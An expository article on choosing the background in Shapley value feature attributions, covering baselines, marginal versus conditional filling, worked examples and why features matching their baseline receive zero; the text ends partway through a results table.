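# Choosing the background in Shapley explanations, and why some features receive exactly zero

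## How a Shapley attribution is computed and where the background enters

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs, called features, a number. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. In a credit-scoring model, for example, the features might be an applicant's income, age and debts, and the output is the credit score. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, name credit scoring, underwriting, medical diagnosis and crime prediction as areas where decision-makers and regulators have come to need explanations of individual predictions.

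Many of the attributions in use are Shapley attributions, which use a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) unified several earlier methods in a framework called SHAP. The best-known software for computing Shapley attributions is also called SHAP.

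Every Shapley attribution depends on a comparison. If a high income added 20 points to a score, then the score would have been 20 points lower with some other income in its place, and someone had to choose that other income. The background is the input, or collection of inputs, that supplies these other values. A background of one input is called a baseline, and the input whose prediction we want to explain is called the explained input. The choice of background affects the size of every attribution and, less obviously, which attributions are exactly zero.

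### The formula

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The profit when the group S comes to work is v(S). How much an employee contributes depends on who is already there, since she may add a lot to an empty office and very little to a full one. Shapley's rule has the employees arrive one at a time and credits each with the average rise in profit when she arrives, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

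In symbols, with d players in a set N, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! different orders, the players after i can follow in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are d! orders altogether. With three players, i's contribution to the empty group has weight 1/3, its contribution to each one-member group has weight 1/6, and its contribution to the other two players together has weight 1/3.

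In any one order, the rises add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one. Since this total is the same for every order, the averages φᵢ also sum to v(N) − v(∅). Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry records Shapley's result that only this formula satisfies a short list of axioms. Merrick and Taly use a version with four axioms: efficiency, symmetry (players who always contribute equally receive equal shares), linearity (adding two games together adds each player's shares) and the dummy property (a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero).

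### Why the user has to supply replacement values

When the rule is applied to a prediction, features replace employees and the model's output replaces profit. A coalition is a subset of features that keep their values from the explained input while the rest are absent. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition.

Unlike a company, which still has a profit with half its staff, a credit model built on income, age and debt has no output for income and age alone. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) starts from this problem. Most models need all their features to make a prediction, but the Shapley formula needs a function that accepts any subset of them. Someone must therefore choose how to extend the model to partial inputs, because the model itself doesn't determine how.

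One way to handle absent features is to train a separate model for every subset of features, which Lundberg and Lee list among the older methods for linear models. But ten features alone have 1,024 subsets. Chen and colleagues also object that the extra models will be imperfect and unrelated to the original, so they don't explain it satisfactorily. Most methods therefore keep the original model. They take the present features' values from the input being explained, fill in the absent ones from elsewhere, and run the model on the result. KernelExplainer, a general-purpose routine in the SHAP software, fills them in from a background dataset that the user supplies. If that dataset is a single row of zeros, absent features are set to zero.

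The background enters the calculation at this point, through v, and nowhere else. When no feature is present, the completed input is simply a row of the background, so v(∅) is the model's average output over the background. That average is the base value. When every feature is present, v(N) is the output f(x) for the explained input x. Efficiency then becomes

f(x) = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d.

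The left side is fixed once the model and the explained input are. A different background can change everything on the right.

The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems and, for larger ones, a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the data with a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats attributions computed from a random sample of training rows as estimates of those the full training set would give, but it treats a k-means summary as a different background, with its own value function and its own correct attributions. A user who summarises the data to save time therefore changes what the attributions measure. This change is separate from sampling error, which arises because an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) coalitions for each of the d features, usually too many for software to evaluate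 in full.

### Three definitions of absence

Lundberg and Lee define the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given only the values of the present features. Here x_S denotes those values, X_R denotes the remaining features, treated as random variables, and E denotes an average. They then simplify the definition in two steps, as follows.

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

≈ E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], if the features are independent of each other,

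≈ f(x_S, E[X_R]), if the model is also linear.

The first approach is conditional filling, which some authors call observational. It gives absent features values that are likely given the present ones. In an example from Chen and colleagues, body weight is present and body mass index is absent, so conditional filling uses only body mass index values that are plausible for that weight.

The second line is marginal filling, also called interventional filling. It draws the index from the whole background regardless of the weight, so some completed inputs may describe people who could not exist.

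The last line needs only one model run per coalition, because a single baseline, the average row, supplies every absent value. Users can also choose a different baseline. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) study the general case, v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) for any baseline b, as a method in its own right.

Marginal filling averages the model's output over the background rows, and Shapley values are linear in v, so a feature's marginal attribution is the average of the attributions it would get with each background row as the only baseline. Merrick and Taly build their account on this decomposition and note that it does not cover conditional filling. Under conditional filling, the rows that supply the absent values change from one coalition to the next, so there is no fixed set of baselines to average over.

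Lundberg and Lee offered the second and third lines as approximations to the first. Later authors mostly treat the three as competing definitions, which is reasonable because they differ when the assumptions fail. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that marginal and conditional filling agree only when the features are mutually independent.

A toy example from Merrick and Taly illustrates the difference. A moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire. The input records an applicant's sex and whether they lift well, but the model uses only sex, and outputs 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. In the population, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not, so the average output is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two features.

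Under marginal filling, fixing "lifts well" leaves the expected output at 0.9, because sex is still drawn from the whole population. Sex receives 0.1 and lifting receives 0. Under conditional filling, fixing "lifts well" raises the expected output to 1, because every good lifter in this population is a man. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.05 on average, even though the model never uses lifting.

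### A worked example with three features

Take the model

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ + 4x₃

and the explained input (1, 2, 1), for which the output is 2 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 14. Suppose one user chooses the baseline (0, 0, 1) and another chooses (0, 0, 0). Each of them has eight coalitions to evaluate.

| Features present | Completed input, baseline (0, 0, 1) | Output | Completed input, baseline (0, 0, 0) | Output |
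|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 10 | (0, 2, 0) | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 2, 1) | 14 | (1, 2, 0) | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | (1, 0, 1) | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 2, 1) | 10 | (0, 2, 1) | 10 |
| all | (1, 2, 1) | 14 | (1, 2, 1) | 14 |

With either baseline, feature 1 adds 2 when feature 2 is absent and 4 when it is present, because the product x₁x₂ is zero unless both features are present. Feature 1 comes before feature 2 in half of the orders, so its attribution is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. By the same reasoning, feature 2 adds 6 or 8, and its attribution is 7.

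The two users' attributions differ only for feature 3. Against the background (0, 0, 0), feature 3 adds 4 to every coalition, so it receives 4. The attributions are 3, 7 and 4, which sum to 14, and the base value is 0. Against (0, 0, 1), feature 3 adds nothing to any coalition, so it receives 0. The attributions are 3, 7 and 0, which sum to 10, and the base value is 4. The user with this background would see zero for the feature with the largest coefficient in the model, because its 4 units are already included in the base value.

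The attributions of features 1 and 2 stay the same here only because feature 3 does not interact with them. With the baseline (0, 2, 0), the base value is 6 and the attributions are 4, 0 and 4. Feature 1's attribution rises from 3 to 4, although its value and baseline value have not changed.

The same model illustrates marginal filling. If the background holds both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the attributions are 3, 7 and 2, the averages of the two sets above, and the base value is 2. Using only the average row (0, 0, 0.5) would give the same figures here, because the two rows differ only in a feature that enters the model linearly. With the rows (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), the average row gives the wrong base value. The model's outputs for those rows are 0 and 14, which average 7, but its output for the average row (1, 1, 0) is 6.

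### Why a feature that matches its baseline receives zero

The zero for feature 3 follows from a general fact about baselines. Suppose feature i has the same value in the explained input and in the baseline, and let S be any coalition without i.

1. The completed inputs for S and for S ∪ {i} could differ only in position i, and there both hold the same value, so they are the same input.
2. Hence v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 0 for every S, and φᵢ, which is a weighted sum of these differences, is 0.

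The argument uses no property of the model, so feature 3 would still receive zero if its coefficient were 4,000. Under marginal filling, the same proof holds if every background row matches the explained input on that feature. In the two-row background above, one row does not match, and feature 3 receives 2.

With an all-zeros baseline, features often have the same value as the baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) gives the example of a neural network with binary features that mark whether something is present. Every feature with the value 0 gets a contribution of zero, however much the absence affects the prediction. Chen and colleagues give a simpler example, a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and an all-zeros baseline. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are changed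 to match, his gender receives −10, even though the two models make identical predictions about him.

### The dummy property and its direction

The second line of the proof applies the dummy property, under which a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that such features can also be removed from the game without changing the other features' attributions. Against the baseline (0, 0, 1), features 1 and 2 therefore form a two-player game, and their attributions are (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (6 + 8)/2 = 7.

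The property guarantees that a feature with no effect on the output receives zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) stress in *Null importance* that the converse is false, because a feature can also receive zero when it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others by amounts that cancel.

In the dummy property, "no effect" means no effect on the value function, and a feature can affect the value function without affecting the model, or the reverse. With (0, 0, 1) as the background, feature 3 in the worked example doesn't change the value of any coalition, even though it has a large effect on the model. Lifting ability in the hiring example is an unused feature, meaning that its value never changes the model's output, but under conditional filling it changes the value of a coalition and receives an attribution of 0.05.

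Sundararajan and Najmi state the dummy property for the model, so that every unused feature must receive zero. Baselines and marginal filling satisfy this version, because a change in an unused feature cannot alter the output for any completed input. Conditional filling can violate it. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that all the variants satisfy the original game-theoretic version and that one should not run the two together. They are right about the logic, but it does not decide which version a person reading an attribution ought to want. (The missingness property in Lundberg and Lee's paper, which gives zero to features missing from the explained input, is a different condition again.)

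### Where the views differ

Sources disagree on whether conditional or marginal filling is the standard choice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional filling as the standard in the field. But Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses marginal filling by default, and *RelShap* (2026) describes default Kernel SHAP the same way.

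People disagree about what it means for a feature to be absent. It might mean that the feature takes a neutral value, though *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) questions whether tabular data often have one. It might mean that the feature's value could have come from any member of a comparison group, which someone then has to define. Or it might mean that the value is unknown and one should infer it from the features still present, even if features the model doesn't use then receive credit. People who disagree about this also tend to disagree about whether an unused feature must receive zero, whether a feature should receive zero merely because it matches its reference value, and whether a zero implies that the feature is irrelevant.

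## The case for a single uninformative or neutral reference

Shapley's formula needs an output for the case in which every feature is absent. The most direct way to supply one is to choose a single baseline input that carries no information.

Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants who score below 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.35. If the baseline scores exactly 0.5, the attributions sum to −0.15, which is the applicant's shortfall. If income gets −0.20 and savings get +0.05, the applicant can see how each feature moved the score relative to the bank's cutoff. A single baseline also takes less computation, since a background of 100 rows needs 100 times as many runs of the model. And an auditor can look at the one row and judge whether it makes a sensible comparison.

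### DeepLIFT's reference value

SHAP took the idea from DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the network on the explained input and on a reference input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers in a single pass, giving each input feature a share. The shares add up to the whole difference. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the result as a fast approximation of the Shapley values for the same reference.

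"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" calls the reference a default or "neutral" input and leaves its choice to the user's knowledge of the field. It advises asking what one wants to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, it uses all zeros because the area around the digit is zero. For DNA sequences, it uses the average frequencies of the four letters, or averages the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. So even the paper that introduced the neutral reference did not always rely on a single one.

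Lundberg and Lee wrote that DeepLIFT's reference value represents "a typical uninformative background value". Typical and uninformative are different requirements. An income of zero is hardly typical, and an average income is typical but still carries information about the applicant. To fit DeepLIFT into SHAP, Lundberg and Lee interpreted the reference as the mean of the data.

*SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, part of AWS's documentation for SageMaker Clarify, says that a baseline with very low information content is often desirable. It suggests building one from the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature.

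### Zeros and averages

An all-zeros baseline assumes that zero means absence. This is true for word counts, and LIME, an earlier explanation method, removes a word by setting its count to zero. But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it poorly represents a missing measurement. The meaning of zero also depends on how the user prepared the data. After standardisation, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its spread, an all-zeros baseline sets every feature to its mean.

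The linear model of height, weight and gender from Chen and colleagues shows how much depends on such conventions. A man's gender received 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. To see why, suppose that being a woman adds 10 to the output. With women coded as 1, the model contains the term 10g. The zero baseline is then a man, and the explained man's gender receives 10 × (0 − 0) = 0. With men coded as 1, the same model has a constant that is larger by 10 and the term −10g. The zero baseline is now a woman, and his gender receives −10 × (1 − 0) = −10. Both figures are correct for their comparison, but a user who simply accepts the default has not knowingly chosen either comparison. (The baseline also has a height and weight of zero, so it describes nobody.)

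Using the mean as the reference removes this problem. In a linear model, a feature with coefficient w receives w times its distance from the mean. If half the people in the data are women, the man's gender receives −5 under either coding, since 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 with women coded as 1 and −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 with men coded as 1.

However, the protection covers only shifts and changes of scale. The mean of two people's incomes, 10,000 and 1,000,000, is 505,000. If the model's input is the logarithm of income instead, the mean of the logarithms corresponds to an income of 100,000. Two models that make identical predictions can therefore have different mean baselines.

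Chen and colleagues add that the mean of a discrete feature is often not a value the feature can take. Half male and half female, for example, never occurs in their data, and a feature with several unordered categories has no midpoint. They think the mean can work well for linear models, but warn that a neutral baseline may not exist.

### Blank text and blank images

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Deleting a token shifts all the later ones forward and may leave an ungrammatical sentence, so researchers often replace it instead. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the padding token, which software adds to bring texts to equal length. This assumes that padding in the middle of a sentence has no effect. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) compute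 Shapley values for models that answer questions about videos, replacing absent words with whitespace and absent frames with zeros. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the internal vector of the end-of-text marker, although that marker means that the text is over.

Another candidate is a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) favors it, arguing that zeros and means can add artificial information, as a grey patch does in an image, while a mask removes a word's meaning without this side effect. That is plausible for a model trained on masked text, but a model trained only to predict the next token has had no chance to learn that a mask means "unknown".

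*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, was trained to reconstruct texts in which masks replace some of the tokens. The mask therefore comes to mean roughly "no information at this position", and the partly masked texts that coalitions require resemble the training data. Such a mask is the most convincing uninformative reference available for text, but it requires control over the training, so it does not help someone explaining an existing model.

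Tests have not settled the choice either. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mean, padding and mask baselines for text. It used integrated gradients, which is related to Shapley attribution and adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the explained input. The mask baseline did best on one measure but worse than the zero baseline on another, and the paper chose zero because it was consistently among the best.

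For images, using a black baseline means treating black as missing information, so the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. The mean of a large photo collection is a uniform grey, so grey parts get no credit instead. Using a blurred copy of the image means treating fine detail as the information. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out, this gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring barely changes them. Random noise favours no colour, but a single draw will match some pixels by chance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored three versions of integrated gradients with black, mean and blurred baselines, and each version did best with a different baseline.

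All these candidates look empty to a person. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also empty for a model. They gave a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, images made entirely of common baselines, and it confidently predicted some class for most of them. They also found a trade-off, because the baselines that lowered the classifier's scores most also took images furthest from the training data.

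Picard and colleagues therefore computed a baseline from the model itself, by adjusting an image until the activations entering the network's last layer were close to zero. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the standard ones. The resulting image varied greatly between networks, and they concluded that no image can carry zero information for every model. Even this baseline may not give a neutral prediction, because the last layer adds its own constants, which may favour some classes.

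### From a neutral input to a neutral output

If an input that looks blank can produce a confident prediction, one can define neutrality by the prediction instead. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, by Izzo, Lipani, Okhrati and Medda, does this for classifiers. They call an output α the neutrality value if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction falls above or below it. For the bank in the example above, α is 0.5.

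Many inputs produce an output of α, so Izzo and colleagues restrict the search to what they call fair baselines. For a model with a single layer, whose output rises or falls steadily with each feature, a number p between 0 and 1 determines the whole baseline:

x_j = the p-quantile of feature j, if its coefficient is positive,

x_j = the (1 − p)-quantile of feature j, otherwise.

In a credit model where income raises the score and debt lowers it, p = 0.3 gives an applicant with income at the 30th percentile and debt at the 70th. Raising p increases income and reduces debt together. Within the data's range, the output is lowest at p = 0 and highest at p = 1. If the model and the feature distributions are continuous, the output must equal α at some p in between. The algorithm starts at p = 0 and raises p in small steps until the output is within a set tolerance of α. A yes-or-no feature breaks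 the continuity assumption because its quantiles jump from one value to the other.

Networks with several layers are harder, because a feature can raise the output through one unit and lower it through another. Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a small single-layer model and make a separate copy of it for each unit it feeds in the next layer. Starting from the output, they find the inputs that would bring the last unit to α, then use those as targets for the units before it, and so on back to the features. Each copy in the first hidden layer gets its own baseline. Two hidden layers of ten units give 100 baselines and a third layer of ten would give 1,000, so the computation grows exponentially with depth.

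The extension also loses much of the original appeal, because an auditor no longer has a single row to inspect. The method uses all these baselines at once, so an absent income can have one value in one part of the network and another elsewhere.

Izzo and colleagues compared their baseline with four others: all zeros, the average, the data distribution, and the row furthest from the explained input. They generated 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features and two classes. They also used a credit card default dataset with 23 features and 29,351 clients. From it they drew a balanced sample of about 300 clients to limit computation.

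One test replaced features with their baseline values and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far the prediction was from 0.5. Only the neutral baseline brought this distance steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. But this baseline is designed to produce an output of about 0.5, so the distance had to end near zero once every feature was replaced. The test shows that the method works as designed, but it doesn't show that its attributions are better.

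The other, more independent test replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model, and measured the loss in accuracy. The data's own distribution did best on the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two rank features about equally well. The neutral baseline's advantage is therefore the meaning of its base value.

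In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also recommend a baseline on the decision boundary, but a different one for each explained input. It should lie within the data and be the boundary point closest to that input. Their algorithm steps back and forth between examples of the two classes until the prediction reaches 0.5. In their synthetic tests with integrated gradients, the closest boundary point gave only positive attributions, which they count as an advantage because mixed signs can result from a path that crosses the boundary several times.

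A linear model shows a drawback of this choice. The closest boundary point lies in the direction of the coefficients, so each feature's distance from its baseline value is proportional to its coefficient w. Its attribution is w times that distance, which is proportional to w². Two applicants with the same score therefore receive identical attributions, even if one has a high income and the other has low debts. The attributions describe the model but don't show what was particular about either applicant.

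### Real rows with neutral predictions

A baseline built from quantiles may not match any real row in the data. In the July working paper *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) proposes using real rows while keeping the neutral output, which is the model's average prediction. A companion paper, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), justifies this value as the best constant prediction for a case about which nothing is known.

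Hentschel's method can use either the average or a decision threshold as its reference, but the two are neutral in different senses. Suppose 20% of borrowers default and the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 30%, the attributions sum to +10 percentage points against the average and −20 against the threshold.

The procedure takes a fixed number of rows, such as 100, whose predictions are closest to the neutral value. It then shifts this window slightly up or down the list of rows ordered by prediction, until the average prediction of the selected rows is as close as possible to the neutral value. The SHAP software uses these rows as an ordinary background. The selection involves no randomness, so repeating it on the same data and model gives the same rows.

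Hentschel's regression example is the model

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂,

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean input (0, 0) gives an output of 1, but the average output is 2, because the squared term averages 2 over the data. A mean baseline therefore explains the wrong gap, and collecting more data does not help. A random background of 100 rows had an average output of 2.17, while 101 rows selected by Hentschel's method averaged 2.00.

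The other example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, trained on part of a set of 1,797 small images. With ten classes, a neutral background must bring all ten scores to their average levels at once, which a search along a single p, as in the method of Izzo and colleagues, generally cannot do. Hentschel measured how far each background's average scores were from neutral. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for 100 selected images. Most of the improvement over a black image comes from using 100 real images, even if they are chosen at random.

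### What a neutral prediction leaves open

The base value determines what the attributions for an input sum to, but not how the features divide that sum. Hentschel's regression model shows how much the division can vary. The input (0, 0) has an output of 1, which is one unit below average. Every reference in the table except the mean input has an average output of 2. The figures for the selected rows follow from the averages Hentschel reports.

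| Reference | Base value | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single input (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Single input (−0.62, −0.62) | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Single input (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 101 selected rows | 2 | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Whole population | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The inputs (1.62, 1.62) and (−0.62, −0.62) are equally neutral, but switching from one to the other reverses the signs of both attributions. The first is less realistic because both values are near the 95th percentile, but realism does not determine which of the other neutral inputs to use. The companion paper suggests using the neutral input closest to the mean when an audit requires a single reference. This is a reasonable convention, though "closest" again depends on the units of the features.

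Using many neutral rows avoids having to pick one, but it oddly gives x₂ more than half of the gap even though the explained input's x₂ is exactly average. This happens because rows with outputs near 2 tend to have a higher x₂ than the population does. Using the whole population as the background gives the same base value but attributes nothing to x₂. Hentschel acknowledges that the two backgrounds share a base value and replies that they are suited to different questions, since the population includes rows with predictions far above and far below 2. Still, someone who asks why a prediction is below average might well expect a feature with an average value to receive none of the gap.

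Even with a neutral reference, the inputs that mix its values with the applicant's can be unrealistic. Suppose the applicant has an income of 200,000 and debts of 150,000, and the neutral row has an income of 30,000 and debts of 2,000. The coalition that contains only debt combines an income of 30,000 with debts of 150,000. The training data may contain no such person, and the model's output for that input may be unreliable. Hentschel concedes this point and treats it as a separate question, the choice between marginal and conditional filling. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem for integrated gradients, where a straight line from an all-zeros baseline can begin well outside the data.

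Some authors reject the search for a neutral baseline. Anh (2025) holds that AI models, unlike the economic problems from which these methods came, have no truly neutral baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the baseline should be chosen without regard to its output, and gives the example of an object detector whose output for a completely black image is not neutral. On this view, any input can serve as the baseline, as long as the user reads the attributions as explaining the difference between two particular inputs. A bank could then compare a refused applicant with a specific accepted applicant, whom it would have to identify.

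## The case for a population of reference cases

The bank could compare the refused applicant with many people instead of one accepted applicant. The argument for this is that no single baseline is uninformative, because any feature that matches its baseline value gets no credit. If the background has many rows, a feature would have to match every row to get zero credit for this reason, which is much less likely.

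In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained an image classifier's predictions for pictures of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich, first against an all-black image and then against 1,000 random training images. The black pixels made up much of each object but received little credit against the black image, whereas dark pixels received a large share against the training images. The evidence is mostly visual, since nobody knows how much credit a black pixel deserves, but the change is in the expected direction.

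### An average of single comparisons

Under marginal filling, the attribution for a background of many rows is the average of the single-baseline attributions. Merrick and Taly prove this, as do Chen, Lundberg and Lee, and the proof is short. Let the background have m rows, and let v_k be the value function when row k is the only baseline.

1. Marginal filling averages the model's output over the rows, so v(S) = (1/m) Σ v_k(S) for every coalition S.
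2. What feature i adds to S is therefore also an average: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = (1/m) Σ [ v_k(S ∪ {i}) − v_k(S) ].
3. Shapley's formula multiplies these differences by weights that depend only on the size of S, and adds them up. The weights are the same for every row, so φᵢ(v) = (1/m) Σ φᵢ(v_k).

We can check this with the three-feature model from the first section, f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ + 4x₃, and the explained input (1, 2, 1).

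| Background | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rows | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Computing the last line directly gives the same answer. With both rows as background, the average output is 7 when no feature is present, 10 when only feature 1 or only feature 2 is present, and 14 when both are. Each of the two features adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages 3.5. Feature 2's attribution was zero against the second row alone. It is now nonzero because the first row differs from the explained input on that feature. Feature 3's attribution is still zero because both rows match the explained input on feature 3.

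The result also lets users measure sampling error. If the background is a random sample of N rows, the attribution is a sample mean, and its 95% confidence interval is that mean ± 1.96s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the single-row attributions. Merrick and Taly computed this interval for a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from five features, explaining an hour for which it predicted 210 rentals. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day received an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so its sign was uncertain. With the full test set as the background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. KernelExplainer warns users that the background is large when it has more than 100 rows.

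### Setting an input versus observing it

Lundberg and Lee offered marginal filling only as an approximation to conditional filling. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that marginal filling is itself the correct choice.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers that enter the model. Suppose high earners tend to have large savings. Someone who observes that an applicant earns 200,000 will expect large savings too, and so a higher score. But if a bank employee intervenes by typing 200,000 into the income field, the savings field doesn't change. They argue that an attribution should describe interventions, because it is meant to explain how each input contributes to the output.

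In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to the values x_S, whatever they would otherwise have been. Since the model's inputs are the only direct causes of its output, and setting some of them leaves the rest alone,

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the model's output and X_R the absent features. The right side is marginal filling. The derivation needs no knowledge of whether income causes savings in the world. It needs only the fact that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

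The intervention breaks the links between present and absent features but keeps the links among the absent features, so one background row should supply all the absent values. Another variant, joint-marginal filling, draws each absent value separately, which also breaks the links among absent features. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated it the clearest of the variants they saw, although it produces even less realistic inputs.

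Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and found that marginal filling came closer to this than conditional filling did. However, for a linear model, marginal filling computes exactly that product, apart from sampling error. Someone who prefers conditional filling would reject this definition, so the case for marginal filling depends on the causal argument.

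The causal argument is sound, but it answers a narrow question. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the interventions change only the model's inputs, not the quantities those inputs represent. An attribution of 20 points to income does not mean that a raise would add 20 points, since a raise might also change the applicant's savings. Chen and colleagues call the method "marginal" instead of "interventional" to avoid this misreading. Sarpong and Commey consider it the natural choice for debugging a model, and they consider conditional filling the natural choice for measuring how well a feature predicts.

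### Letting the question pick the reference group

Janzing and colleagues explain how to use a background but take the population as given. Merrick and Taly ask which population to use. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, which finds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know what separated it from the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than from all the essays in the pile.

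Merrick and Taly therefore want users to state which group they are comparing against, then draw the background from that group. They applied this to a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. One high-income applicant scored 0.28, too high for approval under a rule that accepts 15% of applications. Compared with all applications, which averaged 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, which averaged 0.05, recent accounts received 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. On those last three features, the applicant was about as creditworthy as the average applicant but less creditworthy than the people the bank accepted.

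How common a value is in the reference group also affects its credit. Suppose a second model in the moving-company example hires only men who lift well. It treats the two features alike, yet with the whole population as background, a man who lifts well gets 0.05 for being a man and 0.45 for lifting. Merrick and Taly call this an artifact of the input distribution. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar example, think that a value further from the average should get more credit for an unusual output. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the comparison is with this population, because nine in ten people in it are men and only half lift well, so lifting does more to set this applicant apart.

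Neither argument supports a reference group that doesn't resemble real people. Merrick and Taly tested a background that draws every feature uniformly from its full range, using a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000. Capital gains received nearly all the attribution, −0.79. The person being explained had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw almost never lands on exactly zero, so this person was compared with a group in which almost everyone had capital gains.

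### What the average hides

An average can hide large differences between the comparisons behind it. In the bike-rental example, the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-row comparisons. But that attribution was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the hour's average was only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the hour hardly mattered.

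Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread before trusting the average. They also suggest using k-means clustering to group the background rows by the attributions they produce, and reporting an average for each group. The table shows some of the income model's results for a well-educated person whose predicted chance of a high income was surprisingly low.

| Reference rows | Average prediction | Marital status | Education | Capital gains |
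|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 (10.2%) | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 (55.3%) | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 (4.4%) | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
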